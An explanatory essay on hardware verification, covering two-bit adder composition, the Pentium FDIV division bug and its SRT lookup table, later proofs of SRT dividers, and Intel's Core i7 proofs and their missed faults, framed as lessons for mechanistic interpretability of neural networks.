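# Why understanding every component did not prevent failures in verified hardware and software, and what this means for interpretability

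## What is meant by a component, a specification and a proof

Engineers build complicated machines out of parts that they can describe and check one at a time, but a machine can fail even when they understand every part. Computer engineering offers unusually good evidence about why. Since the 1980s, some engineers have not only documented their parts but also proved mathematically, with a computer checking the steps, that a design does what its specification requires. Parts with such proofs have a good record, yet some of the systems that contain them have failed.

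The same question now matters for mechanistic interpretability, a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, through the computations inside it. Part of the field's appeal is the hope that people who understand the parts of a network can vouch for how the whole will behave.

### A two-bit adder

A circuit that adds two-bit numbers (0 to 3, or 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary) is small enough to check by hand. It consists of two identical one-bit adders, each of which adds one column. As in school arithmetic, a column takes a digit from each number and a carry from the column to its right, and produces a digit of the answer and a carry for the column to its left. The one-bit adder is a *component*, a part that engineers can describe and check separately. The two adders wired together make the *system*. Its *system-level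 behaviour* is what the whole circuit does in use, including any effect that no single part produces.

A *specification* states precisely what a component or system must do. For the one-bit adder Melham and Norrish, in *Modelling Hardware in Higher Order Logic*, give a single line of arithmetic, in which every term stands for a 0 or a 1:

2 × carry-out + sum = a + b + carry-in

That line doesn't say how to wire the circuit. In *Specification and Verification II*, Gordon works through one design that meets it. The sum is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, and the carry-out is 1 when at least two of them are. Gordon checks the design by writing out all eight combinations of the three inputs.

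Now join two of these adders. Write the numbers as a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, the answer as s₁s₀, and the carry on the wire between the columns as c. The two component specifications become:

right column: 2c + s₀ = a₀ + b₀ + carry-in

left column: 2 × carry-out + s₁ = a₁ + b₁ + c

Double the second line and add it to the first. The term 2c then stands on both sides and cancels, which leaves:

4 × carry-out + 2s₁ + s₀ = (2a₁ + a₀) + (2b₁ + b₀) + carry-in

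This is the specification of a two-bit adder. In this step, called *composition*, engineers derive a property of the whole from properties of the parts. The derivation works for any one-bit adder that meets its specification, but it assumes that c means the same thing in both lines, which requires a wire from the right column's carry output to the left column. Suppose a technician connects the left column to the right column's sum output instead. Both components still meet their specifications, but the machine computes 1 + 0 as 3. This is an *emergent failure*, a failure of the whole in which every component met its own specification.

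For adders of any width Gordon uses a different argument. He treats the circuit as a procedure that works through the columns from right to left, and finds a condition that holds after every column. After i columns,

2ⁱ × carry + (the answer so far) = (the last i bits of A) + (the last i bits of B)

Before the first column, with no carry coming in, both sides are zero, so the condition holds. If it holds after one column, the one-bit specification guarantees that it also holds after the next. It therefore holds at the end, however many columns the adder has. A condition that holds at the start and is preserved by every step is called an *invariant*.

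This arithmetic leaves out time. In a real circuit the carry takes a moment to pass from column to column. The University of Washington's *Ripple-carry adders (cont’d)* gives the worst case as a sum such as 1111 + 0001, where the carry has to pass through every column. The two-bit version is 3 + 1. If another part of the machine reads the answer before the carry reaches the left column, it gets 2. The proof assumed that the inputs hold steady and that nothing reads the output too soon. A condition like this on a component's inputs or surroundings is an *environment assumption*, and here it does not appear in the formula. *Mike Gordon and hardware verification* (Paulson, 2023) points out that such logical models leave out both gate delays and overheating; designers use other tools for these.

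### Testing and proof

The two-bit adder has five input bits, including the carry-in, so it has 32 possible inputs. A circuit this small can be tested on every input, and that complete test is as good as a proof.

Testing every possible input is impractical even for a single instruction. Processors store fractions and very large numbers in a format called floating point. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues note in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that an instruction combining two 80-bit floating-point numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. At the Core i7's launch speed of 2.66 billion cycles a second, trying one pair per cycle would take more than 10³¹ years. Until the factory makes the first chip, engineers can test only a simulation of it, and a simulation of the full Core i7 ran at two or three cycles a second. All the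 simulation a large server farm completes before manufacture covers only a few minutes of a real processor's running time.

Testers therefore try only a sample of inputs. They list every interesting situation they can think of and feed the design random inputs weighted towards those situations, hoping to also hit the ones they did not think of. Even Kaivola and colleagues, who were arguing for an alternative, describe the resulting designs as remarkably clean. But the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation, quoted in *Floating-Point Verification* (Harrison, 2007), applies to any sample: testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain.

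*Formal verification* is mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a design meets its specification for every input the specification allows. The algebra for the two-bit adder was a small proof of this sort, although no computer checked it, since its letters stood for any bits. Intel's engineers used a similar technique called symbolic simulation, in which they ran the circuit on variables instead of particular 0s and 1s. The output is then a formula, which a tool can compare with the specification. Paulson explains that, in general, the statement to prove is that the implementation implies the specification, meaning that the specification permits every behaviour the design can produce.

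Kaivola and colleagues proved for each operation that the result equals what the specification gives for the same source data, provided that certain basic constraints, constraints on the environment and constraints on the circuit's internal state all hold. The engineers did not know all these conditions beforehand. When a proof attempt failed, they had found either a design error or a missing assumption, and in the second case they added the assumption and tried again. To guard against assuming too much, they turned the environment assumptions into automatic checks that ran during simulations of the full chip, and these checks exposed a number of bad assumptions. They had to prove the constraints on internal state separately, using an invariant with roughly 800 clauses, and they call finding such invariants "something of a black art".

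Intel's proof work took about twenty person-years and covered the processor's execution cluster, which does the calculations for more than 2,700 internal operations. Intel dropped the usual coverage-driven random testing for this cluster. Three bugs reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other cluster, and Intel had to fix them before full production. The comparison was not controlled, since this cluster suited the method and the team could reuse years of earlier proofs. It is still good evidence that thorough proof can match or beat thorough testing on a commercial product.

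*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) defines a proof as a mechanised and logically sound argument, applied to a formal model of a system, that establishes one or more properties of the model. Harrison describes a chain from what people actually require, to a mathematical specification, to a mathematical model of the design, to the physical system. The proof connects only the specification and the model. It applies to the running machine only as far as the specification captures what people wanted, the model matches the hardware, the assumptions about the environment hold, and the *trusted base*, the unproved tools and equipment on which everything else depends, works correctly.

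### The parts of a neural network

Nobody writes a specification for the inside of a neural network. Developers design a training process that produces the network, and in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025).

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its *weights* are the numbers set during training, billions of them or more, and they stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while making a particular prediction, so they change with the input. Current language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of *layers*. Each token has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for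 Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how a single neuron contributes to this stream by adding one fixed list of numbers, scaled by how active the neuron is.

*Attention heads* move information between tokens. The best-known kind is the induction head, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes as attending to repetition and copying information across positions. If a text has mentioned "Ripple adders" and the word "Ripple" appears again, an induction head makes "adders" a more likely next word. Researchers have found other specialised heads, such as successor heads, which deal with ordered sequences (*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, 2026).

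Among these parts, researchers look for features and circuits. A *feature* is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something describable, such as a topic or a grammatical role, and a *circuit* is a set of connected parts that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a feature more technically, as a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any single neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, so one neuron may take part in several unrelated features. This was the leading account for years but is now disputed. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that people misread the classic evidence for it and that most individual neurons make sense as they are. Shone and Dunlap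 also report that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. The designers of an adder chose the boundaries between its components, but researchers have to find them in a neural network and do not yet agree on what the unit is.

Researchers learn what a part does by switching it off, or by replacing its activation with one from a different input, and measuring how much the prediction changes. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes the replacement method, activation patching, as one of the field's foundational techniques. For example, a model should continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher runs the model again on a sentence with other names, copies the activation of one attention head from that run into the original one, and checks whether "Mary" becomes less likely. Researchers have used such experiments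 to split the task into smaller jobs. Some heads detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and some copy the remaining name to the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) considers this one of the field's strongest results, but warns that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. The *faithfulness* of such an explanation is how closely it reproduces what the network really computes, which is hard to measure.

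Sharkey and colleagues hope that interpretability will help people monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit their internal mechanisms, and predict how they will act in untried situations. They propose breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Two leading teams have since adopted less ambitious goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it can measure progress directly. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now gives more weight to safety work likely to produce benefits within 18 months.

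### Documented, understood, proved

People often say that engineers "know" a part, by which they might mean that somebody has documented it, understands it well enough to predict what it will do, or has proved it correct.

Documentation can be complete without explaining anything. A neural network's weight file lists every weight, but hardly anyone could tell from it what the network will do. Documentation can also be long and still have gaps. Intel's informal description of its processor instructions filled two volumes, but Kaivola and colleagues found that the chip's auxiliary internal operations often had no precise documentation, and these took the most effort to specify.

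Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a neural network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, even on arbitrary inputs. An explanation that researchers have checked only on sentences of one pattern does not meet that standard. But the definition can also be met by using such knowledge for other practical goals, such as controlling the network, and someone could do that with much less complete knowledge.

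A proof covers every input its specification allows, but if the specification is wrong, the proof can succeed on a faulty design. One of the three Core i7 bugs was in an operation that Intel had verified. The operation stored floating-point numbers, and in one situation the chip wrongly signalled an event when the number was negative infinity. The formal specification had marked that signal as a "don't-care", meaning that any outcome was acceptable, so the proof succeeded, and a more rigorous proof against the same specification would also have missed the bug.

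People also call things proved when nobody has proved them. Viper was a British microprocessor of the 1980s for safety-critical uses such as civil aviation, and its promoters advertised a proof that the chip conformed to its specification. Cohn, who carried out the proofs, knew of no proof at or near the level of the logic gates (*The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*). The completed proof concerned the flow of control between steps in an abstract model. It did not check the chip's arithmetic, because the same expression stood for the arithmetic unit on both sides of the comparison.

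So the well-known failures are not all evidence against the same method. The Pentium division bug of 1994, which led Intel to set aside about $475 million, is often the first example people give of a chip failure. Intel's first concerted effort to prove its floating-point circuits correct came with a later processor, the Pentium Pro. Engineers had documented and tested the Pentium's divider, so its failure is evidence about the limits of documentation and testing.

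## The Pentium division bug of 1994

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993. Its floating-point divider worked out two bits of the answer per step, twice as many as the divider in the earlier 486, but for a small set of number pairs it gave wrong answers. Coe, in *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, gives the best-known example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727:

correct answer: 1.33382045

Pentium's answer: 1.33373907

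Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and then multiplying the result by 3,145,727 should give back 4,195,835, but the Pentium's result gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too low. People still call the fault the FDIV bug, after the chip's floating-point division instruction.

The fault was in a lookup table inside the divider. The algorithm that used the table dated from the 1950s, and engineers had described it in many papers, so Intel's designers had good reason to think they understood this part.

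### Long division in base 4

In school long division, each digit of the answer has to be right before you can go on to the next. *SRT division*, named after its independent inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, relaxes this requirement by allowing negative digits. Suppose you divide 870 by 30 and guess 3 for the tens digit. That is too much, since 870 − 900 = −30. You can keep the 3 and write −1 for the units digit, which gives the correct answer, 30 − 1 = 29.

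The Pentium worked in base 4, where each digit is worth two bits, and used the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Doubling a binary number only means shifting it by one place, whereas tripling it takes more circuitry, so it helps to have no digit 3. The chip treats the divisor d as a number between 1 and 2 and keeps a running remainder p, which starts as the number to be divided. At each step it picks a digit q, subtracts q times the divisor and multiplies what is left by 4:

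new p = 4 × (p − q × d)

The answer is the first digit, plus a quarter of the second, plus a sixteenth of the third, and so on. Edelman (1997) works through 1.875 divided by 1 in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*. The first digit is 2, which leaves −0.125, and multiplying by 4 gives −0.5. The second digit is −1, which leaves 0.5, and multiplying by 4 gives 2. The third digit is 2, which leaves 0, so the answer is 2 − 1/4 + 2/16 = 1.875. The divider could also have picked 0 as the second digit. Multiplying the remainder by 4 would then have given −2, and a third digit of −2 would have led to the same answer, 2 + 0 − 2/16 = 1.875.

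This freedom has a limit. The most that the current digit and all later ones can account for is 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + …, which adds up to 8/3. So the remainder must never be larger than 8/3 of the divisor, in either direction. This condition is the divider's invariant. To preserve it, the divider has to pick a digit within 2/3 of the true value of p/d. The subtraction then leaves at most 2/3 of the divisor, and multiplying by 4 brings that back to at most 8/3. Each digit is therefore valid over a certain range:

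| Digit | Valid when p/d lies between |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4/3 and 8/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 and 5/3 |
| 0 | −2/3 and 2/3 |
| −1 | −5/3 and −1/3 |
| −2 | −8/3 and −4/3 |

Where two ranges overlap, the divider can use either digit. If it picks a digit outside its range, the remainder breaks the invariant, and no later digits can correct the error. Edelman warns against the popular misreading that the overlap lets SRT division correct its own mistakes.

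Because of the overlaps, the chip can use approximate values of p and d to look up a digit in a table. The Pentium's table had 16 columns for the leading bits of the divisor and 128 rows for the leading bits of the remainder, making 2,048 cells. Each column covered divisors within 1/16 of each other, and each row covered remainders within 1/8. The chip should never use the cells outside the 8/3 limits, and Intel filled those cells with 0.

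### A lookup that can land one cell low

The Pentium used a *carry-save adder*, which stores the carries as a separate number, to avoid waiting for them at every subtraction. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, illustrates this in decimal by adding 499 and 222. The columns give 611, with a carry into the tens column and another into the hundreds. These carries make 110, and adding them to 611 gives the true total, 721. The Pentium likewise held its remainder as two numbers and added them in full only at the end.

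The table needs a single number, though, so the chip rounded both numbers down to a multiple of 1/8 and added the results. Rounding two numbers down can lose more than rounding down their sum. If the remainder is 3.4 and the chip holds it as 1.7 + 1.7, each half becomes 1.625 and the total is 3.25, whereas rounding 3.4 directly would give 3.375. The lookup therefore landed either in the right cell or in the one directly below it.

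The designer of the table has to allow for lookups that land one cell too low. With exact lookups, the boundary between the 1s and the 2s could run anywhere between 4/3 and 5/3 of the divisor, where either digit is valid. If the remainder is just above 5/3 of the divisor, only the digit 2 is valid, but the lookup may land one cell lower, so that cell must also hold a 2. The upper limit for this boundary therefore drops by 1/8. The lower limit stays where it was, because a lookup never lands higher than the true remainder. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, which first appeared in 1995, Pratt (2005) gives the general rule that a line drops by 1/8 if it limits a boundary from above and stays in place if it limits a boundary from below. The lines at 5/3, 2/3, −1/3, −4/3 and −8/3 of the divisor all drop.

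The line at 8/3 runs along the top of the table. Cells above it can hold anything, but every cell just below it that the remainder can reach must hold a 2. Some remainders just under the line land one cell too low, where the entry is 2, but others land in their proper cell, which must also hold a 2.

In the Pentium's table, the upper boundary of the cells holding 2 followed the 8/3 line lowered by 1/8, so 16 cells that should have held 2 held 0. Pratt found the other five boundaries correct. Shirriff notes that papers on SRT division had already described the carry-save effect.

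### From a wrong digit to a wrong answer

Pratt works through an example with a divisor of 18/16, or 1.125, and a remainder of 3. This remainder is exactly 8/3 of the divisor, the largest the invariant allows. The correct digit is 2, and so is every later digit.

| | Correct divider | Pentium at a bad cell |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 3 | 3 |
| Digit | 2 | 0 |
| After subtracting digit × divisor | 0.75 | 3 |
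| After multiplying by 4 | 3 | 12, which wraps round to −4 |
| Next digit | 2 | 0 |
| Next remainder | 3 | −16, which wraps round to 0 |

The chip could represent remainders only from −8 up to 8, so 12 wrapped round to −4, much as a car's mileage counter rolls over. With this divisor the remainder should never fall below −3, so the cell for −4 was also blank and the lookup again returned 0. The second wraparound reduced the remainder to 0. The exact values 18/16 and 3 just miss the bad cell, but pairs of very slightly smaller numbers can hit it and lose the remainder in the same way. The other four bad cells that a division can reach lie in columns just below divisors of 21/16, 24/16, 27/16 and 30/16. In those columns, the first wraparound brings the remainder back into the allowed range, and the division continues normally from a wrong number.

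When the Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, it got the first eight quotient digits right (1, then −1 six times, then 2) but picked 0 for the ninth, which should have been 2. Edelman proved that the first eight digits are correct in every division, so when both numbers lie between 1 and 2, the answer is never off by more than about 0.00005.

### How often the error occurred

Shirriff would have expected 16 wrong cells to cause roughly one bad division in a thousand, but the rate for random numbers was about one in 9 billion. His simulations show that the low rate was luck. Wherever two digits were valid, Intel's table happened to hold the higher one, so the chip subtracted more and kept the remainder away from the top edge. With an ordinary adder, no division would have reached the wrong cells. The carry-save adder's low lookups allowed divisions to reach five of them, and the other 11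 never caused errors.

Edelman showed that a division can enter a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, which he calls the foothold. The division can reach the foothold in a way that leads to the bad cell only from the very top of the −1 or −2 region. This requires a divisor whose fifth to tenth binary places are all 1s, as Coe and Peter Tang had already proved. Producing an error took both the table and the adder, but the failure was not emergent, because one component, the table, did not meet the divider's requirements.

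Intel's own tests found the fault in mid-1994, after the chip was on sale, and the company quietly corrected the design. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that his Pentium gave a wrong value for 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, so he emailed magazines and other contacts, and the news spread online. Andreas Kaiser then ran about 25 billion random reciprocals and posted 23 that failed. Tim Coe, who had designed floating-point circuits, wrote the failing numbers out in binary, worked out from the pattern what kind of divider would produce them, and built a software model of it. The model predicted that 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 would fail. Coe didn't own a Pentium, so he drove to a computer shop and confirmed the error on one there.

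Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. Its white paper, *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (Sharangpani and Barton, 1994), estimated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also had a competing processor, calculated that it could happen every 24 days, and stopped shipping the machines on 12 December. A week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip and took a charge of $475 million.

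The two estimates differ so much because they are based on different assumptions about which numbers are divided. The rate of one in 9 billion holds if every pair of numbers is equally likely, but the divisors that can trigger the bug cluster just below 18/16, 21/16, 24/16, 27/16 and 30/16. Doubling a divisor makes no difference, so the bug affects numbers just below 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 and their doubles. Rounding errors easily produce such numbers, for example 2.99999999.

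Pratt tested this with a program that started with only the number 1. It repeatedly picked numbers from a collection, added, subtracted, multiplied or divided them, and put the result back in. It kept two copies of the collection, one computed with a software workaround that divided correctly and the other with the faulty instruction. Of the first 50 million divisions, 12 were wrong, about one in 4 million, which is more than a thousand times the rate for random data. Errors also spread to later results. After a long quiet period, two earlier errors set off a burst of about 1,700 wrong numbers, and counting those raised the rate to one in 30,000 divisions. In a separate test, Pratt subtracted a millionth from each whole number up to 100 and divided the results by one another. About one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. For example, the Pentium calculated 4.999999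 ÷ 14.999999 as 0.333329 instead of 0.33333329.

Shirriff finds such tests contrived. He argues that anyone whose data contain numbers like 4.999999 has already lost some accuracy, and that Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the bug in real work. This is a fair point about how much harm the bug did, and Pratt's collection of numbers was no more a typical workload than random pairs are. But Pratt's collection started from 1 rather than from damaged data. The figure of one in 9 billion applies to one way of choosing inputs, and a user's inputs may be very different.

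### The repair and the disputed cause

Intel stored the table as a *programmable logic array*, a grid of transistors in which each row recognises a pattern of input bits and sets the digit for all the cells that match. Shirriff photographed a repaired chip under a microscope, worked out the table from its transistors, and found that Intel had filled every unused cell next to the 2s with another 2. No remainder should reach those cells, but if the designers are wrong about the top edge, the division now reads a 2 there, which is the digit it needs. Newspapers had reported that Intel added transistors to supply the missing entries, but the repaired table was smaller. The old table had a jagged edge between the 2s and the 0s, and each jag needed its own row. Removing that edge reduced the table from 112 rows to 74.

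The chip had a built-in test for this table. A circuit ran through every possible input, condensed the outputs into a checksum, and compared that with the expected checksum. The test could catch a manufacturing defect in a single transistor, but not the division bug, because the faulty table held exactly the values Intel had intended.

There are three accounts of how the wrong values got into the table. According to Intel's white paper, engineers generated the table correctly, but a script that loaded it into the logic array left out a few entries. This is the most reassuring account. Mike Schmit, who had written a floating-point library, told Dr. Dobb's that the bug "wasn't a conceptual design error" and did not change his confidence in Intel's engineers.

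Shirriff thinks the bug came from a conceptual error. The table in the silicon is missing 16 entries, not just the five that Intel mentioned, and they are the ones that would be left out if someone had lowered the 8/3 line along with the others. A copying mistake would be unlikely to follow a mathematical line so closely. He suspects that Intel's "script" was really the program that calculated the table, which would make the company's statement technically true but misleading.

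Robert Colwell, the architect of Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro, tells a different story in his book *The Pentium Chronicles*. In his version, the Pentium originally used the 486's lookup table. Shortly before release, managers pressed the engineers to save space on the chip, and the engineers shrank the table after writing a proof that this was safe. The proof was wrong, but the testers trusted it and did not test the change thoroughly. Shirriff points out that the 486 divided one bit at a time and had no such table. The Pentium's logic array also had eight empty rows, which anyone trying to save space could have removed. Colwell worked in Oregon and the Pentium team was in California, so he may have heard the story second-hand.

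The wrong line is the best supported of these explanations. Pratt had suspected it in 1995 without seeing inside the chip. In *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit*, Bryant (1996) reports, crediting Coe, that a table for the same algorithm in a 1990 textbook chapter by David Goldberg contains the same basic mistake. It treats some cells as out of range when a division can reach them. If an expert made this error in a textbook, Intel's engineers could easily have made it too. Edelman also thought the mistake was more sophisticated than simple carelessness. But the chip shows only which values Intel used, and nobody has published an internal document that shows why someone chose that line.

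### What Pratt concluded

Pratt's first lesson is that tests can meet their coverage target and still miss a bug. Testers often try to exercise every line of code and every table entry at least once, leaving out entries that no input can reach. If they wrongly believe that an entry is unreachable, they leave it out too, and the tests can meet the target without finding the bug. Edelman quotes this passage and calls "believes" the operative word.

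Random tests do not depend on anyone's beliefs, but this bug was too rare for them to find before manufacture. Nine billion divisions take about 75 minutes on a finished Pentium. At the speed of the full Core i7 simulation, they would take several thousand years, although a simulation of the divider alone would run much faster. Better-chosen tests could have found the bug. Edelman cites a program by the numerical analyst William Kahan that picks numbers close to the boundaries between the table's regions, where mistakes are most likely.

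The second lesson is that "manual verification has negative value". Pratt argues that people make mistakes when they check proofs by hand, but feel reassured afterwards and see little point in a proof checked by computer. This is plausible, but the Pentium bug supports it only weakly. Pratt presents no evidence that anyone at Intel had proved the table correct by hand. Colwell's story would be evidence of such a proof, but several of its details are wrong. Some kind of hand argument may still have existed.

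The first lesson fits the known facts better, because someone put a 0 in table cells that a division could reach. Intel had a sound algorithm, a published account of the carry-save effect, five correct boundaries out of six, and a self-test that covered the whole table. These made it easy to believe that the engineers understood the divider, but none of them tested whether that was true.

### Could a proof have caught it?

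Nobody had formally verified this divider, but researchers soon showed that a proof would have exposed the bug.

During the controversy, Randal Bryant of Carnegie Mellon University suggested online that *binary decision diagrams* could have found the error. A binary decision diagram stores a logical function compactly, and two circuits that compute the same function have identical diagrams. Several people were sceptical, so he tried it and reported the result in April 1995. *Verifying SRT Dividers with BDDs* (Bryant, 1995) gives the figures.

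Diagrams for a complete divider would have been too large, so Bryant checked a single step. He specified that if the magnitude of the remainder p is at most 8/3 times the divisor d before the step, the new remainder must stay within the same bound and must equal 4 × (p − q × d), where q is the quotient digit. Because the bound is an invariant, checking one step covers every digit of a division, just as checking one column was enough for the adder. Bryant built his circuit from Coe's model, with about 1,100 logic gates, and wrote the specification as a second circuit of about 4,300 gates that checked the first. The check took ten minutes on a workstation. It succeeded with the correct table and failed when he changed the five entries from 2 to 0. He then had the computer work out every permissible value for each entry, and for those five the only permissible value was 2.

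Bryant estimated the cost at about one person-month, or less than $20,000. He admitted that it is easy to find an error when you already know where it is. He had also tested a reconstruction of Intel's circuit, left out rounding and exponents, and had no reliable way to verify the checking circuit. But his specification did not mention the five cells or depend on anyone's opinion about which cells were reachable, so an engineer who had never suspected the table could have written it.

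Clarke, German and Zhao proved a circuit similar to the Pentium's correct in *Verifying the SRT Division Algorithm Using Theorem Proving Techniques*, using a program that could do much of the algebra by itself. In *Word level model checking*, Clarke, Khaira and Zhao (1996) developed a technique that treats groups of bits as whole numbers and used it to verify SRT circuits for division and square roots, including the logic that controls the steps.

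In *Modular Verification of SRT Division*, Rueß, Shankar and Srivas used PVS, a system for writing specifications and checking proofs, to verify the general theory of SRT division for any base, and then a particular base-4 circuit with its lookup table. Their method addresses the problem in Pratt's first lesson. When someone leaves a table cell blank, PVS automatically adds a requirement to prove that no division can reach it. The verification is incomplete until someone supplies that proof, and no such proof exists for the Pentium's five cells.

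Miner and Leathrum, in *Verification of IEEE Compliant Subtractive Division Algorithms*, later built on this work to design new tables as well as check existing ones. They started from the verified table and adapted it to other kinds of adder, using PVS to find the entries that no longer satisfied the specification. They designed and verified each new table in less than three hours. They also proved that the algorithm, together with a suitable rounding method, gives the results that the international floating-point standard requires in ordinary cases, which the earlier proofs had not shown. *Proof Engineering in the Large*, by Kaivola and Kohatsu, describes Intel's later verification of the Pentium 4's divider.

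## Proofs of chips and the specifications they are checked against

Bryant's check of the Pentium divider worked because he specified both the equation for calculating each new remainder and a limit on its size, 8/3 of the divisor. If he had specified only the limit, a circuit that set the remainder to 0 at every step would have passed.

So a design is correct only relative to a specification. The circuit that always outputs 0 meets the shorter specification but not Bryant's.

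A faulty design can pass its check because the specification is wrong, incomplete or too narrow. The specification for the one-bit adder was 2 × carry-out + sum = a + b + carry-in. If an engineer forgets the carry-in and writes 2 × carry-out + sum = a + b, the specification is *wrong*, and an adder that ignores its carry-in satisfies it. If the engineer writes the right equation but applies it only when the carry-in is 0, the specification is *incomplete*, and the adder can output anything in the four cases where the carry-in is 1. A *narrow* specification applies to every case but covers too little of what people need. If it requires only that the outputs settle within a billionth of a second, a circuit that always outputs 0 can satisfy it.

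Engineers often notice a wrong specification, because a good design fails the proof and someone has to find out why. But they are likely to miss it when the design contains the same mistake. Incomplete and narrow specifications are harder to notice, because good designs and bad ones both pass.

### Intel after 1994

Intel was interested in proof before the Pentium bug, and from 1990 it helped fund academic research by Bryant, Clarke and others, as O'Leary recounts in *Chips with Confidence* (2016). Early in 1995 it set up its own formal verification research group. Harrison, in *Formal Methods at Intel* (2010), credits the bug with considerably increasing investment in formal verification. O'Leary also cites a 2003 estimate that a similar bug would have cost Intel $12 billion by then, given the number of chips it was selling.

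The group began with separate blocks of the Pentium Pro's floating-point unit. In 1997 a bug was discovered in that chip's FIST instruction, which stores a floating-point number as an integer. O'Leary does not say whether any proof had covered it. By the end of 1998 the group had verified the entire unit against high-level specifications, and a computer had checked the argument that joined the proofs of the blocks.

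On the Pentium 4, the chip's own development organisation took over this work, and on the Core 2 it extended the proofs to almost all the circuits that calculate results in the execution cluster. Until then Intel had mostly added proofs on top of full testing, and Kaivola and colleagues explain why managers saw little benefit in them. Thorough testing finds most of the bugs first, so a small proof effort finds nothing new and a large one finds only a few bugs in extreme corners of the design. Proving some parts also doesn't save much testing, because testers still have to target those parts to have a chance of hitting situations that nobody thought of. For the Core i7's execution cluster, Intel therefore tried using proof as the main method.

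Arithmetic was a good place to start because people can specify it clearly. O'Leary, who calls clear specifications "more valuable than gold", gives the example of a unit that multiplies and adds. Its specification is that three clock cycles after the inputs A, B and C arrive, the output, read as a whole number, equals A × B + C. For most other functions, engineers express what they want in English, tables, diagrams and rough code.

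Even in arithmetic, two teams may specify the same operation differently. Harrison proved that Intel's software for functions such as the tangent was accurate, assuming that the chip's basic operations worked. Other engineers had verified those operations in hardware, but against different specifications from the ones Harrison assumed.

### What Intel proved about the Core i7

Five to eight people worked on the Core i7 proofs at any one time, about as many as on a team that relied on testing, or slightly more. Intel had dropped coverage-driven testing for this cluster, but engineers still used simulation for early checks of basic functions and for a moderate amount of stress testing. The design kept changing, so a computer re-ran selected proofs every night and all of them every week.

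The cluster received each internal operation, or microinstruction, through one of several ports, together with its source data, and wrote a result back after a set number of cycles. For every operation and every port it could use, the engineers proved a statement of this form:

basic constraints and environment constraints and internal constraints ⇒ written-back result = spec(operation, source data)

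If the operation is integer addition and the source data are 5 and 7, the written-back result must be 12. In practice, the condition on the result was often looser than an equation, because the specification left some details of the result open.

Everything to the left of the arrow is an assumption. The internal constraints concern the cluster's own circuits, and the engineers proved them from the invariant of roughly 800 conditions. Kaivola and colleagues attribute the invariant's length to power saving, because the chip stops the clock in idle parts. If every clock always ran, a restriction on the cluster's inputs would reach the inner stages by itself within a few cycles. But a stage whose clock has stopped keeps an old value, so the engineers need a further condition to show that this value is harmless.

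The environment constraints are assumptions about the rest of the chip, which these proofs did not cover. For example, a proof might assume that two operations never update the same register in the same cycle. If the rest of the chip sends two operations that do, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. To catch such violations, Intel's engineers relied on checks during full-chip simulation, a practice they had begun on the Pentium 4. A violation could expose either a bad assumption or a mistake in the part of the chip that sent the operations. But the checks could find only violations that occurred in the simulated cycles, so the assumptions had much weaker support than the proofs themselves.

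### The five faults that the proofs missed

Kaivola and colleagues list the five faults in the cluster that their proofs should have caught but did not. Three reached manufactured chips, and full-chip simulation caught the other two.

| Fault | Found in | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip signalled an event wrongly when it stored negative infinity | Manufactured chips | The specification left the signal open |
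| When two program threads reported at the same moment whether they were running 64-bit code, the chip stored one thread's answer for both | Manufactured chips | Nobody had yet done the proof |
| For certain memory loads, the chip reported the wrong kind of fault to the software | Manufactured chips | The rules for exchanges with the memory cluster were wrong |
| The chip marked some exact but extremely small results as rounded | Full-chip simulation | The specification lacked an intended change |
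| Reading certain stored constants corrupted the outcome of the next comparison | Full-chip simulation | Nobody had yet done the proof |

Two of the five came from unfinished proofs. The team was still developing its methods for control logic during the work, and it finished some proofs too late. Testing gives partial results from the first day, but a proof gives no assurance until it is complete.

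The other three came from incorrect specifications. The specification for negative infinity, described earlier, was incomplete, and the one behind the fault with memory loads was wrong. The execution cluster and the memory cluster follow an agreed procedure for exchanging information. The execution cluster followed it correctly, but the procedure did not produce the fault report that Intel's architecture requires. A proof that the cluster obeyed the procedure could not reveal this omission.

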